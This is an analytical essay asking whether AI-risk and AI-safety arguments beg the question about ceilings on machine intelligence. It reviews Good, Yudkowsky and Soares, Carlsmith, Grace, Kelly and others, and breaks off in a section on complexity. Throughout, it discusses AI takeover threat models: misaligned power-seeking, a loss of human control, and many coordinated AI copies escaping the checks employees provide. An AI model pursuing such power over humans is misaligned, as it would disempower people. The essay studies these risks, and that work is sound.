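# Limits on machine intelligence: do the arguments for AI risk and for AI safety beg the question?

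## What is the dispute about limits on machine intelligence?

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how capable AI systems can become, and whether they can become capable enough to endanger humanity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord credits the modern form of the question to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process behind it, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

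Such a process, or continued ordinary research, might produce a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. Some people expect that to end in catastrophe. Others make an argument for safety, that AI will not be catastrophic because its capability is limited. (Confidence that engineers will give AI systems good goals is a separate reason for optimism.) Each camp accuses the other of assuming what it ought to show. Critics of the catastrophe argument say it assumes that intelligence has no upper limit, and their opponents answer that the sceptics assume a limit close to human ability.

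Both positions appeared in an exchange in 2023. On 29 March, *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence since 2001, according to the magazine's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* reprints the passage. Yudkowsky wanted an international ban on large training runs.

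In the online discussion that followed, one critic replied that the case rested on a claim that intelligence has no upper limit, whereas the data show its usefulness falling off sharply, as a logarithm or a power law. The critic compared a self-improving AI to an amplifier whose output feeds back into its input, so that the signal grows until it reaches the supply voltage. An AI, on this view, would stop improving once it ran out of better algorithms to find, computing power, information about the world, or the money and robots needed to act in it.

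A defender of the essay answered that this skipped many positions in between. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or a point past which more of it is not worth the computing power. But the defender said that humans are not yet approaching that point, and that more intelligence can be worth pursuing long after returns begin to diminish.

The critic responded with the example of a machine that has to persuade a stranger to do something for it. The critic put the chance of success at 10 per cent with human intelligence and 20 per cent with infinite intelligence, and argued that thousands of tasks like this stand between a machine and control of the planet. Elsewhere in the thread, the critic multiplied the chances that each of the four barriers would fail and got 0.000025 for a rapid takeover. With only 25 per cent confidence in each barrier, the same calculation gives 0.32, more than ten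 thousand times as high, so the result depends heavily on the confidence assumed. The multiplication also treats the barriers as independent, though a machine that found much better algorithms would presumably need less computing power. The defender's reply offered no evidence that humans are far from the limit.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

Neither side set out its case in steps, so any version with numbered premises is a reconstruction, and it needs some vocabulary.

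The critic's list includes money and robots, which are not forms of intelligence. They matter because the danger of an AI system would come from its optimisation power, which is its ability to steer the world into states that rank high by its own goal and would be unlikely without the system. A chess engine has a great deal of optimisation power, but only on the board. A ceiling is a level of capability that a system cannot pass. The effective ceiling is the level at which progress stops in practice, and it may be far below what physics allows. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. In noughts and crosses the headroom is zero, since a careful child can already play perfectly. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a hostile or misdirected system could cause a catastrophe that humans could not stop.

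With these terms the argument for catastrophic risk runs roughly as follows.

1. AI developers will go on making systems more capable until they reach the effective ceiling.
2. The effective ceiling lies above the danger threshold. *(Premise about limits.)*
3. At least one system beyond the danger threshold will be hostile or misdirected.
4. Such a system will probably use its capability in a way that brings about a catastrophe.
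5. Therefore AI will probably cause a catastrophe that humans cannot stop.

And the argument for safety:

1. Only a system beyond the danger threshold could cause a catastrophe that humans could not stop.
2. The effective ceiling lies below the danger threshold. *(Premise about limits.)*
3. No system gets past the effective ceiling.
4. Therefore no AI system will cause such a catastrophe.

The argument for safety depends entirely on its premise about limits, because premises 1 and 3 are true by definition. Anyone who grants the premise about limits has to accept the conclusion. In the argument for risk, someone can grant the premise about limits and still reject the conclusion, by holding that developers will stop in time or that the systems will turn out to have harmless goals. Even if the argument for safety succeeds, a system below the threshold could still do a lot of damage, though not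 damage beyond human power to stop.

As reconstructed here, the risk argument has no premise that intelligence is unlimited, and the safety argument has no premise that the limit is near human ability. Those are the assumptions that opponents of each argument complain about. Determining whether real authors rely on these stronger claims requires checking their texts.

### Why "is there a ceiling?" is the wrong question

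The capability of any physical system has an upper limit. Ord studies equations in which capability becomes infinite at a definite date, but says he is not sure anyone in the field believes this will happen. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the technological singularity, found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

The simplest model of a self-reinforcing process has capability A grow at a rate proportional to itself, dA/dt = kA, which gives an exponential curve. To add a ceiling, we subtract a term that starts out tiny but grows faster than the first. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, and the curve begins as before, then bends and levels off at the height K. Everyone in the dispute can accept the second equation, but they disagree about how K compares with the danger threshold.

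That comparison differs from the one between K and human ability. If no AI system ever thinks better than the best human researcher, headroom is zero, but a company might run a million copies of a system that matches that researcher at high speed, and the group might well pass the danger threshold. Ord makes a related point about pace: if AI merely sped up its own development tenfold, with no change in the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of human-only progress every year, and with it many of the dangers. Conversely, AI might far surpass every human in every science and still be unable to defeat eight billion people who control the power stations. Better defences against engineered viruses or computer intrusion would also raise the threshold, so the premise about limits is partly a claim about human institutions.

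The comparison only requires ranking intelligence as higher or lower, which helps because Ord finds no agreement on how to assign numbers to it.

Two other things are often mistaken for ceilings in this debate. One is diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less capability, or each further unit of capability adds less effect. Ord tabulates how capability grows under different laws of return. If the rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the capability already reached (dA/dt = 1/A), capability still grows as the square root of time. If the rate falls exponentially with capability (dA/dt = e^(−A)), capability grows as the logarithm of time, which is slow but eventually passes every finite level. The critic's logarithm therefore implies no ceiling by itself, although the critic's claim about persuasion does imply one, at 20 per cent. Steeply falling returns can still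 produce an effective ceiling if people stop paying for improvements, as the defender acknowledged, but that argument depends on prices and budgets as well as on the curve.

The other limit is on speed. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time needed for each cycle of self-improvement can shrink towards zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks, may take seconds. A minimum cycle time would slow explosive growth to a steady exponential or even a straight line, but would not stop it. The critic's claim that chips, robots and experiments would hold an AI back for decades is mostly about speed. If it is right, people gain time, which they could use to raise the danger threshold, but the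 level itself stays within reach.

### Where progress might stop

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling at which a process of self-improvement might level off.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments in order to learn, could lose a game stacked against it, and might face chaotic systems or other agents whose behaviour it could not predict. A perfect chess player with a lone king loses to any competent beginner who has a king and a queen.
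- There is a limit to intelligence per unit of resource. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow. If a superintelligence with a galaxy to draw on would be smarter than one with a single star, it would be a long time before anyone could build it.
- The hardware paradigm may run out. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of the computing that physics permits for the same resources.
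- So may the algorithmic paradigm. An optimal neural network might get much less intelligence out of a given amount of computing than some method nobody has found.
- Training data may lack what a skill requires, above all context and knowledge that people never put into words. One could imagine a brilliant system that knows every surgical textbook and has no feel for tissue under a scalpel.
- The ascent may stall before any of these, because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Ord describes an agent set to redesign its own scaffold again and again while the model inside stays the same. He expects some improvement, and thinks it very unlikely that the process would take off.

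Only the limits of intelligence itself are final. More energy and matter would raise the ceiling per unit of resource, and the remaining four limits apply only while developers keep using a particular kind of chip, algorithm, body of data or starting system. Three of the critic's four barriers are on this list: scarce algorithms, scarce computing power and scarce information. The fourth, a lack of money and robots, limits what a system can do with its intelligence, so it directly affects optimisation power.

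The list raises problems for both arguments. Ord warns that discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. It might stop well below that, and two explosions that began from different systems need not reach the same level. Someone who argues for risk therefore has to show more than that the physical limits are remote, because a nearer limit may be the effective one. Someone who argues for safety from the limits of silicon, or of today's training data, has to explain why nobody will move on to something else. Neither side can settle the question from growth data alone, since Ord also argues that measurements over a finite stretch of growth can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve.

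### What it means to beg the question

Each side accuses the other of begging the question. In everyday English, "it begs the question" often means that something raises a question, a use that Safire, in *On Language*, counts as a mistake. Logicians use the phrase for a fault in an argument, which they have found surprisingly hard to define.

An argument can be valid and still beg the question. In a valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) uses the simplest example, "P, therefore P", which is valid but still flawed. The arguments for AI risk and for AI safety could both be valid, and either could still beg the question.

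Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) says that each party in a persuasive dialogue must prove a thesis from premises that the other party accepts. Someone who begs the question asks the other party to grant the thesis without such proof. The argument may be formally valid, but it cannot persuade a rational opponent because it does not meet the burden of proof, the duty to supply reasons. Walton distinguishes begging the question from arguing in a circle, which he regards as harmless in some cases, and from arguing from ignorance, where someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false. In a later book, he describes how a circular argument can block the other party from asking legitimate critical questions. In the dispute over AI, the obvious critical question is how anyone knows where the limit on machine intelligence lies.

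Other philosophers look at what a person's beliefs depend on. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed in 1999 that an argument begs the question if one's belief in a premise depends on one's belief in the conclusion, or on one's reason for believing the conclusion. Ritola (2009) explains and tests this account in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, using the example of someone who argues that Jones is a bachelor because he has never married. If the speaker learned that Jones never married while working with the municipal registers, the argument is fine. The same argument begs the question if the speaker first decided from Jones's looks that he was a bachelor, inferred from this that he had never married, and then forgot where the idea came from.

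John Biro developed a rival account based only on the propositions, not the speaker's history. On this account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion. In Ritola's example, a person clearly and distinctly perceives that there is a God and concludes that there is one, but the only alternative to God is a demon who makes all perception unreliable. The person can't justifiably rely on the perception without first being justified in believing that there is a God. Ritola would keep both accounts. *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question* (2006) tries to resolve a broader split in the literature between theories based on knowledge and belief and theories, like Walton's, that start from the rules of dialogue.

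We don't need to choose among these theories to discuss the dispute about limits. Borrowing from them, we can say that an argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has independent reason to accept. A premise about limits can have this flaw. Someone who feels sure that AI will kill everyone might infer that the ceiling on machine intelligence must be high enough for that, while someone who finds the idea absurd might infer that the ceiling must be low. Each then presents the inferred ceiling as a reason for the belief it came from, much as the forgetful speaker did with Jones.

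Stating a hypothesis is different from using it to prove something. Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes an argument, which is a set of premises and a conclusion, from its uses, such as proving something, explaining it or figuring it out. A researcher who says "if the effective ceiling lies above the danger threshold, these safeguards will fail" makes no claim about where the ceiling is. The researcher has to justify the premise only when they drop the "if" and tell someone that the safeguards will fail.

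Ritola treats begging the question as a special case of using an unwarranted premise, so a premise can be unwarranted without begging the question. For example, nobody in the thread supported the critic's figures of 10 and 20 per cent for persuasion. The figures were weak evidence, but they did not beg the question, because an experimenter could measure how much persuasion improves with capability without taking a view on whether AI will end in disaster.

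Showing that a person's argument begs the question does not show that their belief is unreasonable. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, agrees with other epistemologists that a piece of reasoning can be permissible even when the reasoner cannot present it as an argument without begging the question. Someone might be right about the limits on machine intelligence, and reasonable in thinking so, without being able to say anything that would persuade a doubter.

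To test a charge of begging the question, then, one asks two things about the premise under attack.

1. Is the premise needed? Take it out, or put a weaker one in its place, and see whether the conclusion still follows. If "the effective ceiling lies above the danger threshold" supports the conclusion as well as "intelligence has no ceiling" does, an objection to the stronger claim leaves the argument standing.
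2. Does someone who doubts the conclusion have independent reason to accept the premise? The doubter here is a type of person and not one stubborn individual. *Begging the Question*, a contribution to a debate among philosophers in the early 1970s, notes that people usually judge the charge by the beliefs of the person, "or the sort of person", whom the argument addresses. The reason also has to be one that the doubter could hold without already believing the conclusion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, went looking for reasons of that sort in hominid evolution, in Moore's Law and in the record of chess machines, and proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on cognitive investment, so that everyone could see which curves the historical record had already ruled out.

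## Do arguments for catastrophic risk assume that there is no limit?

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that they do. He listed five assumptions behind the expectation that a superhuman AI will soon take over, and wrote that there is no evidence for any of them. The fourth is that "intelligence can be expanded without limit". He argued that temperature, speed and space are all finite as far as scientists know, so reason is presumably finite too.

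Kelly's opponents can grant that point, but his next question is harder to answer. People picture the limit as far above us, the way we are far above an ant, and he asks what evidence they have "that the limit is not us". Humans might be at the maximum, or a short way below it. His charge is that people who warn of catastrophe need the limit to be well above human ability, and have only assumed that it is. That charge applies even if nobody has called intelligence infinite.

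Kelly's own examples contradict the idea that humans are at the maximum of everything. He grants that a calculator beats us at arithmetic and a search engine at memory, and that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. He thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, that every mind has to trade some of them off against others, and that no single machine will beat us at all of them. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. But machines as a group do, and a takeover might require only that machines as a group outdo us.

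Later critics have made related complaints. David Stephen quotes a September 2025 review in *The Atlantic* in which the reviewer objects to treating intelligence as a discrete, measurable thing that grows with resources and processing power. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport writes that almost all believers in superintelligence, when pressed long enough, fall back on the answer that if we make an AI slightly smarter than ourselves, it will make one smarter still.

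### Three premises about headroom

A risk argument could rest on any of three claims, and critics tend to attack the last of them.

1. Some headroom exists. AI systems can do better than the best humans at some tasks that matter.
2. The headroom reaches the danger threshold.
3. The headroom is practically unbounded, so that for any purpose humans care about, a superintelligence may as well be all-powerful.

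For a single mind, each claim is stronger than the one before, though many minds working together could satisfy the second without the first. Kelly's fourth assumption is the third claim, but the argument for risk reconstructed earlier requires only the second.

Heninger and Johnson write in *The Power of Intelligence* that people often assume the third claim implicitly. To find limits, the two authors imagine a superintelligence with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power, subject only to the laws of physics, and look for things that even it could not do, such as predict a chaotic system far ahead. This is a sound method, because no lesser mind could do those things either. But showing that such a superintelligence could do something does not show that a system somebody actually builds could do it.

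A commenter on their essay complained that it conflated two questions, whether intelligence can go far beyond the human level and whether a superintelligence would be omniscient. The commenter answered yes to the first and no to the second, and gave the example of an AI that imitates 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. This AI could do as much thinking as about 125,000 present-day human populations, but it still couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead.

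### What the main texts claim

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, warned that the paper was speculative and offered no blueprint. In its most famous passage, he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, which assumes that there is enough room above human ability for such a machine. If there isn't, the machine can't exist and his conclusions about it don't apply to anything. It is fair for Good to suppose the machine in order to ask what would follow, but the passage then gives no reason to think that the room exists.

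According to Good, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the machine could design better machines. Newport keeps hearing this answer, but better machines could go on designing better machines forever without getting far. Suppose the second machine adds 10 per cent of the first one's capability, the third adds 5 per cent, the fourth 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine would improve on the last, but none would ever be more than 20 per cent more capable than the first. Kurzweil described a milder case to Kelly, in which each further level of a mind's hierarchy takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so even exponential growth in the inputs adds levels at a steady pace. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong, although humans would still be far behind, because the first machine was far ahead of them by definition.

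Good was arguing for building an ultraintelligent machine, not for catastrophic risk. He wrote in his opening sentence that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was also familiar with the idea that progress might level off. Three years earlier, in a discussion of programming, Good (1962) remarked that it is "not easy to see where the saturation point will be". He seems to have meant the saturation of what programmers could get out of computers, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of ultraintelligent machines.

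The philosopher David Chalmers took up Good's argument in a 2010 paper. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied by raising a difficulty connected with the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Muehlhauser (2012) agreed with McDermott about the mathematics but denied that it weighed against an intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's sense, he wrote, the explosion requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". That requirement includes much of the first premise. A program could meet it and still be unable to solve the hardest problems efficiently. Meeting it would also not settle whether the program could defeat humans.

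Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states outright that human abilities to plan, learn, communicate and reason are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", and gives reasons. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second and send signals at some hundreds of metres a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A computer the size of a warehouse is free of these constraints. Carlsmith cites the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which notes that a modern processor cycles about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and that light carries a signal about a million times faster than a nerve does. He also points to differences in ability between people and between species, and to what machines can already do in calculation, games and image recognition.

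Someone who rejects the idea of AI catastrophe can still look up the firing rate of a neuron. So these are the kind of independent reasons that critics say the argument lacks when they accuse it of begging the question. But they support only the first premise. They show that the raw materials of thought could be far faster and more plentiful than they are in a brain, and Carlsmith infers from this that better learning and reasoning are "very likely" possible. They don't show how much better anyone could get at persuading a parliament, for example.

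Bostrom's book is also known for its scenarios. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* groups Bostrom with Yudkowsky, who wrote a 2008 essay, as authors who argue that a fast leap in intelligence is possible and describe how an AI might rapidly come to dominate humanity. The paper treats how far AI could surpass humans and how easily it could do so as separate questions. A scenario can show how a system with given powers might win, but it doesn't help answer either question, so the claim that those powers are attainable needs a separate argument.

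Carlsmith's remark about hard limits is background to his report, not one of the six premises of his main argument. The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them. This requires headroom only in some tasks. The fifth premise, that unintended power-seeking by such systems will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, is a claim about the danger threshold. The argument does not depend on the idea of practically unbounded intelligence. Carlsmith also relies less on recursive self-improvement than earlier writers did. He assigned each premise a probability and estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, which he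 raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The first chapter covers, among other questions, whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get, as they note in *Resources for Chapter 1*, part of the book's online supplement.

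They answer that brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near them. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the same supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports this with a calculation about speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, on their figures, fire about a hundred times a second, so transistors are at least ten million times faster. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in series to do the work of one neural spike, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as a lower bound on one aspect of what physics permits. The calculation leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that needed many more than a thousand steps in series. It also assumes that somebody has worked out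 how to make a computer do the right sort of thinking.

When readers ask whether AI developers will run out of data or electricity, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the human body, which runs on about 100 watts and learns from much less data than present AI systems do (*But won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This is good evidence that human-level thinking is possible with that little power and data, but it is no evidence about thinking above the human level. They accept that AI techniques may "hit some sort of wall" before superintelligence arrives.

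*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also replies to Kelly's point about dimensions. Nobody can say which of two siblings is smarter if one is better at composing and the other at writing novels, but if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. This reply works only if the two thousand skills include the ones that confer power, and the supplement does say that AI will surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance.

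None of this requires unlimited intelligence, but a conclusion as strong as "everyone dies" requires a strong version of the second premise. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it will almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. A system barely past the danger threshold might try and fail, through bad luck or an unforeseen countermeasure. Anyone who is sure that every plan is doomed must therefore think that AI systems will get well past the threshold or have a great many attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more certainty than Carlsmith does, so they need the limit on machine intelligence to be further above the threshold.

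### From "smarter than us" to "able to defeat us"

The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* contains a bare version of this step: an agent that plans, persuades and coordinates better than people do will be in a position to take over the resources and institutions that matter most. A reader who doesn't ask how much better the agent has to be may picture one so much better that the conclusion seems obvious.

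Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes how this happened to him. He became convinced that an intelligence explosion would suddenly produce a machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put the probability well below 50 per cent, yet the scenario dominated his thinking and made slower or more manageable futures feel unreal. He suspects that it has affected many people who work on AI safety in the same way, though he says he has no basis for concluding that it has led to bad decisions in the effective altruism community. This is only one person's account, but it shows how somebody can reason from the third premise without asserting it, or even believing it when asked.

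An argument can also assume an all-powerful agent by definition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of this, saying that their book "smuggles their conclusion into the definition of intelligence itself". If a superintelligence is defined as an AI that can outwit humanity however it likes, then it could defeat us by definition, but a long run of progress on exams and programming tasks is no evidence that one is coming. If it only has to far outdo the best humans at cognitive tasks, that progress is relevant, but the claim that it could defeat us needs its own support. An argument is fallacious if it uses the weaker definition to show that superintelligence is coming and the stronger one to show that it would win.

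Carlsmith avoids this. In a footnote he explains that by "more intelligent" he means better at planning, learning, communicating and the like, not optimisation power or success in achieving objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares devote their sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", to the step. The chapter covers, among other topics, how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, as they note in *Resources for Chapter 6*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The charge of smuggling is too strong if they argue for the step at chapter length. The chapter's argument may still fail, and the reviewer for Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI's revolt would succeed as one of the questions the book leaves unsettled.

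Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives the most thorough list of objections to the step. Grace considers systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In the basic case as she describes it, such systems could take control of the future from humans in two ways. They could destroy humanity quickly, by becoming exceptionally intelligent or by finding destructive ideas only slightly beyond human minds. They could also accumulate power and resources gradually. Only the scenario in which they become exceptionally intelligent needs anything like the third premise.

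Grace's main objection is that humans do not owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in present-day America who can order drinks from across the oceans because he has access to what millions of other people worked out and saved up. By her account, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI system twice as clever as anyone alive would not necessarily have technology twice as good.

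She adds that intelligence competes with other advantages, such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, which humans may refuse to give to machines. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far too small to let them dominate the world. This figure is weak evidence about AI because it compares members of one species who can all buy the same technology. Her comparison across species is stronger evidence, since elephants do not rule over gnats. Carlsmith, who notes that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands, similarly concedes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

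Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors to show that a relatively small advantage in science, technology and strategy can be enough for one group to dominate another without having better brains. But if the Spanish had no better brains than the Aztecs, their advantage came from the accumulated work of a society, which is Grace's point about Bob. Local allies and smallpox also helped the Spanish. The example supports the risk argument if AI systems can build up or take over that kind of inheritance, but it does little to show that a clever machine would win without it.

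Grace says that headroom varies by task. She estimates that forks are 95 per cent as good as they can be, so there is almost none in their design. There may be a lot where humans use clumsy methods or where thinking time is the bottleneck. She guesses that there is plenty in the domains that matter for power, but calls this an open question. She also notes that human performance will keep improving, because people will have AI tools of their own.

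Even if AI systems acquire real power, the argument for catastrophic risk needs a further step. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly grants that they will acquire substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. He counts money as a form of power, and one party can become rich while others keep what they have. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The gaps she identifies in the argument weaken the case for near-certainty much more than the case for Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent.

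### Speed, copying and coordination

Most of Grace's doubts are about one or a few machines that are somewhat cleverer than a person. But she thinks AI systems that together equalled a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. So the amount of thinking matters as well as its quality, which suggests a version of the risk argument that could hold even if Kelly is completely right and human intelligence is the limit.

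Suppose that no AI system ever gets past the best human expert in any field. A company has a system that matches one expert, and enough hardware to run 100,000 copies of it at ten times human speed. Each copy does ten years of work in a calendar year, so together they supply

100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 expert-years of work a year.

If the tenfold speed covers only the pace of thought, this estimate is too low. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so machines running continuously would bring the total to more than four million person-years. By Grace's figures, the Manhattan Project took about 300,000 person-years, or a hundred thousand people working for three years. Even at the original estimate, the copies would match that in under four months, although they could not do physical work such as building the factories.

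Copies might also work together better than the same number of people would. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to be able to trade experiences directly, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems will beat humans at coordinating and at absorbing existing human knowledge.

The figure of a million expert-years a year ignores duplicated effort. Copies of one expert know the same things, have the same blind spots and are likely to try the same ideas first. How much output this wastes depends on the work. If a group's useful output grew with the square root of its size, so that four times as many researchers got twice as much done, 100,000 copies would be worth about 316 independent experts. At ten times the speed, they would supply about 3,160 expert-years a year. The square root is an assumption, and it might greatly understate output for work that divides easily, such as checking a large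 body of code for errors.

It also leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds progress back. He writes that cells grow at their own pace and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Suppose that experts spend half of their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. Thinking ten times faster cuts a one-year project to 0.55 years (0.5 waiting and 0.05 thinking), so each copy does the work of 1.8 experts rather than ten. Combined with the square root, this leaves about 575 expert-years of work a year. A research institute can do that much, and many such institutes have existed without ending humanity. The copies could recover some of the loss by running experiments in parallel if they had enough laboratories.

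Some problems can't be solved by adding more people. Grace imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve a problem of level 9 and nobody can solve one of level 10. Human society as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either, and by the same reasoning, neither can 100,000 copies of somebody who can solve nothing harder than level 9. If a takeover depended on one such problem, the copies would need abilities above the human level, which this version of the argument was not supposed to require.

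Grace points out that the chance of a takeover depends partly on how much AI labour serves the machines' own ends and how much goes into the jobs that people assign, an empirical question that she says the basic case does not address. She also observes that corporations pursue goals, have abilities far beyond those of any individual and seek power, yet people do not generally think of them as a threat to human existence. Some corporations already employ 100,000 experts. Carlsmith's answer is that human abilities still constrain a corporation and human values still guide it. It needs employees to carry out its plans, and they can object, resign or call a journalist. Copies of a single system would remove that check, and if the system had a bad goal, all 100,000 of them would probably have it.

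## Do arguments for safety assume a limit close to human ability?

The argument for safety needs an effective ceiling on machine intelligence below the danger threshold. Sceptics offer reasons to expect a ceiling, though critics say they take it for granted that machines will stop somewhere near human ability. The reasons are that every real agent has limits, hard problems get harder very fast, returns diminish, intelligence depends on its surroundings, and humans can already understand anything there is to understand. Most of the people who gave these reasons were arguing against an intelligence explosion, not trying to prove that AI is harmless. Anyone who uses these arguments to show that AI is safe has to check whether the arguments imply a ceiling and, if so, how high it is.

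### From "bounded" to "bounded near us"

The economist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for decision-making under limits of time, memory, information and computation. Every physical agent, including any AI system, decides under such limits. The simplest argument from these limits to safety is that no agent has unlimited powers, so no agent has the power to overwhelm humanity.

Even if every agent has limits, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Humans decide under the same kinds of limits and have still driven other species to extinction. If every agent has limits, then an AI system's abilities have a ceiling, but that doesn't tell us how high it is. To establish that the ceiling is close to human ability, someone would have to show that machines reach their limits at about the same level as brains do in the skills that confer power.

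Yudkowsky calls the mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from one. The comparison shows that the inference is bad, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling on AI is high, because we have independent grounds for thinking that supernovae are hot.

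Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) gives a much more careful version of the argument. It starts from a formula of Bostrom's, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If the system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence and the resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If the resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth tends towards linear.

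He then looks at one skill, prediction, which he takes to be part of getting better at anything else. He models the system as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which begins with prior probabilities and revises them as data arrive. Such a system could try to improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no more accurately than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
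- It can't improve its prior by thinking, because the prior is whatever it believes before it sees any data.
- It can get better data. Here Benthall finds no bound on performance, and he lists the difficulty of doing so as unknown.

So Benthall derives bounds instead of assuming them, but he never says how close humans are to them. People don't revise their beliefs perfectly, neurons are slow, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of what has been written. The gap between human ability and the bounds might be small or enormous. His bounds are also tightest for a system that can improve only by rewriting its own software, without new chips or data, whereas AI companies buy both. Even if he is right that growth would be linear, it would eventually pass any threshold. Benthall himself says that his argument is not decisive against an intelligence explosion.

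In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) lists some physical limits, such as the speed of light, and adds that complex systems can have limits of their own. His example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates that suggests people can keep up only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is at or close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far beyond us. But Dunbar's number is a limit on primates, and it would be strange to expect the same number for software that can keep a file on every person it has dealt with.

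### Hard problems and Naam's arithmetic

Computational complexity theory describes how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Sorting a list twice as long takes only a little more than twice the work. The work grows much faster for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With the best known general methods, each extra city can roughly double the work of finding an exact answer.

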